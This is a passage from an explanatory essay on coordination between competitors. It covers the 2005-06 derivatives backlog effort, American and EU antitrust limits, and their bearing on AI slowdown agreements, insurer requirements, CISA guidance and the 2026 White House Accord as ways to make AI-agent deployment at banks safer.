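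Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Electronic confirmation was already spreading, and the trade association had issued the agreement on transfers shortly before the New York Fed's meeting. But all the dealers GAO interviewed thought the regulators had been instrumental. They may have wanted to flatter their supervisors, though the timing supports their view. After years of separate efforts had failed, the number of trades over 30 days old fell by more than half in four months.

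### Why it worked, and what it left alone

The dealers were helped by the fact that there were only 14 of them, that anyone could count unconfirmed trades, and that the officials who called the meeting included their own supervisors. Probably more important, no dealer had to give up much business. Once every dealer insisted on consent, a client could not get easier treatment elsewhere, so insisting was each dealer's best choice, as waiting is in a stag hunt when the other firm waits. The dealers' business also kept growing, from about 130,000 trades in September 2005 to 191,000 in October 2006. Tightening the terms of buyout loans, by contrast, would have meant turning down deals and their fees.

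The paperwork effort did not reduce the risk in the contracts. Dealers were already measuring how much they could lose from price changes and defaults, and regulators worried that errors might make those measurements wrong. A correctly confirmed contract could still lead to disastrous losses. AIG, an American insurer, sold protection on top-rated mortgage securities and needed a government rescue in September 2008. Its customers knew what it owed them, but it did not have the money. GAO told Congress in 2009 that no single regulator had authority over everyone who traded credit default swaps.

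In March 2008 the New York Fed was still concerned about derivatives paperwork, and 18 banks made new commitments, according to Finextra's *Fed warns of persistent processing problems in OTC derivatives market*.

### What competition law allows

The derivatives dealers agreed on how to keep records and handle transfers, not on what to charge or whom to serve. Prince feared prison if he asked other banks to join him in refusing loosely written loans, and the law treats that kind of agreement much more harshly than one about paperwork.

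The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), the Supreme Court held that beer wholesalers had in effect fixed prices when they agreed to stop giving shops interest-free credit. Banks that jointly tightened their loan terms would have been in a similar position. Prosecutors usually seek prison sentences only for secret cartels, so Prince probably exaggerated the danger of prison, but customers can also sue for three times their losses.

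In antitrust cases, it is a weak defence for competitors to say that their agreement protects the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. Dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers argued that they were protecting patients, but they lost in 1986.

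Suppose five banks write a common test for agents that make payments, publish it and let each bank decide when to launch its agent. They can argue that customers get safer services and that the banks still compete. If they agree that none of them will launch before June, customers lose the chance to choose a bank that is ready in March. It is also fairly easy to defend sharing failure reports that cover technical causes and leave out prices and launch plans. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took a similar view of sharing information about cyber threats.

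Companies have little current American guidance on how far competitors may collaborate. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on possible replacements in February 2026 (Wiley, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, 2026). They were still working on the guidelines in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). The old guidelines presumed that many collaborations were lawful if the participants together had no more than 20% of the market (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026). CEI, a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and security. Meanwhile, companies can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", in which the department states whether it currently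 intends to challenge a particular plan.

European law is more explicit about delay. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement can be exempt if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough competition in place. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, competitors can normally set a joint standard if anyone may take part, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply and anyone can use the standard on fair terms.

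The Commission applied this distinction to carmakers in 2021. It fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. But it did not object to their agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid or developing dosing software together.

### The dispute over slowing AI development

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and asked the American government for a narrow waiver covering some safety conversations. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals that day. Six days later, subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging that this was an illegal agreement to give customers less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI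 and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs do not object to any company slowing down on its own.

Filing a lawsuit doesn't prove that an agreement existed. But the case is also a warning to deploying firms, because a bank's chief executive might face a similar claim after announcing that the bank would wait if its rivals did.

American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that in his personal opinion people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both an exemption and new regulations, which could keep out smaller competitors (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, September 2026). In Europe, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss pacing development (Stanciuc, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown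 in State of the Union*, 2026). That was a political offer and did not change competition law.

The companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the work could begin without one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that existing law leaves more room than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance or review letters. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition. A binding limit from a supervisor largely avoids the antitrust problem, because each firm obeys the supervisor and needs no agreement with its rivals.

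### JPMorgan's letter and the CISA guidance

In April 2025 JPMorgan's chief information security officer, Patrick Opet, published an open letter to the bank's software suppliers. He wrote that fierce competition had led them to put new features ahead of security, and asked them to give security at least equal priority. One of his examples was an AI calendar tool that can read company email and would give the same access to an attacker who broke into it.

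Opet's letter does not bind anyone, but JPMorgan can put security requirements in its own contracts, inspect the suppliers that accept them and stop buying from those that fall short. Few suppliers would want to lose such a large customer, and a single buyer that sets its own terms takes much less legal risk than a group of banks that agree to boycott a supplier. However, Opet asked suppliers for restraint without promising that JPMorgan would deploy its own agents more slowly.

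Government advice reaches deploying firms more directly. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied countries' agencies published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Companies can ignore this voluntary guidance without penalty, and the agencies don't check whether they follow it. It could still help a cautious manager whose colleagues want to copy a faster rival, because the manager can cite official advice instead of relying on personal judgement. Customers could also write parts of it into contracts, and a court might consider it when deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care.

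### What insurers can require

Insurers can make carelessness more expensive without an agreement between the companies they insure. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI and test the AI first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard.

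Suppose an untested agent has a 2% chance a year of causing a $10 million claim, and testing would cut that to 0.8%. Expected annual claims fall from $200,000 to $80,000. If the insurer adds 30% for its costs and profit, the premium falls from $260,000 to $104,000. A company that spends $60,000 on testing saves $96,000 overall, whatever its competitors do.

An exclusion has a less predictable effect. A large company that understands the risk may test more because it will bear the loss, but a small one may not notice the clause, or may expect to go bankrupt before it could pay. Insurers also compete with each other. If one offers cover without requiring a test, others may drop their own requirements to avoid losing customers, much as mortgage lenders matched each other's terms. An insurer that sets premiums based on past claims also has little data to use when the agents are new.

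### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

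A company that broke a voluntary promise would mainly damage its reputation and lose some goodwill in Washington. Lying about having broken it would be riskier, since the FTC can pursue companies that deceive their customers.

All six companies use AI in their own work, but they signed mainly as developers and suppliers. No bank signed, and neither did Amazon, which both sells and uses agents. An auditor at OpenAI might find a flaw in a model that hundreds of companies pay to use, but would have no reason to learn that one of those companies had let an agent approve payments without the usual review.

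| Effort | Who is bound | What someone checks | Cost of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives backlog, 2005–06 | 14 dealers, by their own commitments | Unconfirmed trades, every month | Pressure from supervisors |
| JPMorgan's letter | Nobody, unless a contract adds terms | Whatever the contract allows | Possible loss of a large customer |
| CISA guidance | Nobody | Nothing | No direct penalty |
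| Insurance conditions | Companies that buy the policy | Test or audit results, if the insurer asks for them | Higher premiums or unpaid claims |
| White House Accord | Six AI companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, under standards still to come | Mainly reputation |

Bank supervisors could come closest to repeating the 2005 effort by bringing the largest banks together and counting the agents that can move money but have not passed independent tests. Each bank could commit to reducing its number by a set date, as the dealers did, while still making its own decisions about prices and launches. The count would be harder to trust than the dealers' was, because a bank can declare that its own agent has passed, whereas a dealer could not confirm a trade until the other side agreed to the terms. Supervisors would have to repeat some of the tests, or have another bank's agent testers do so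 under rules that protect confidential information.
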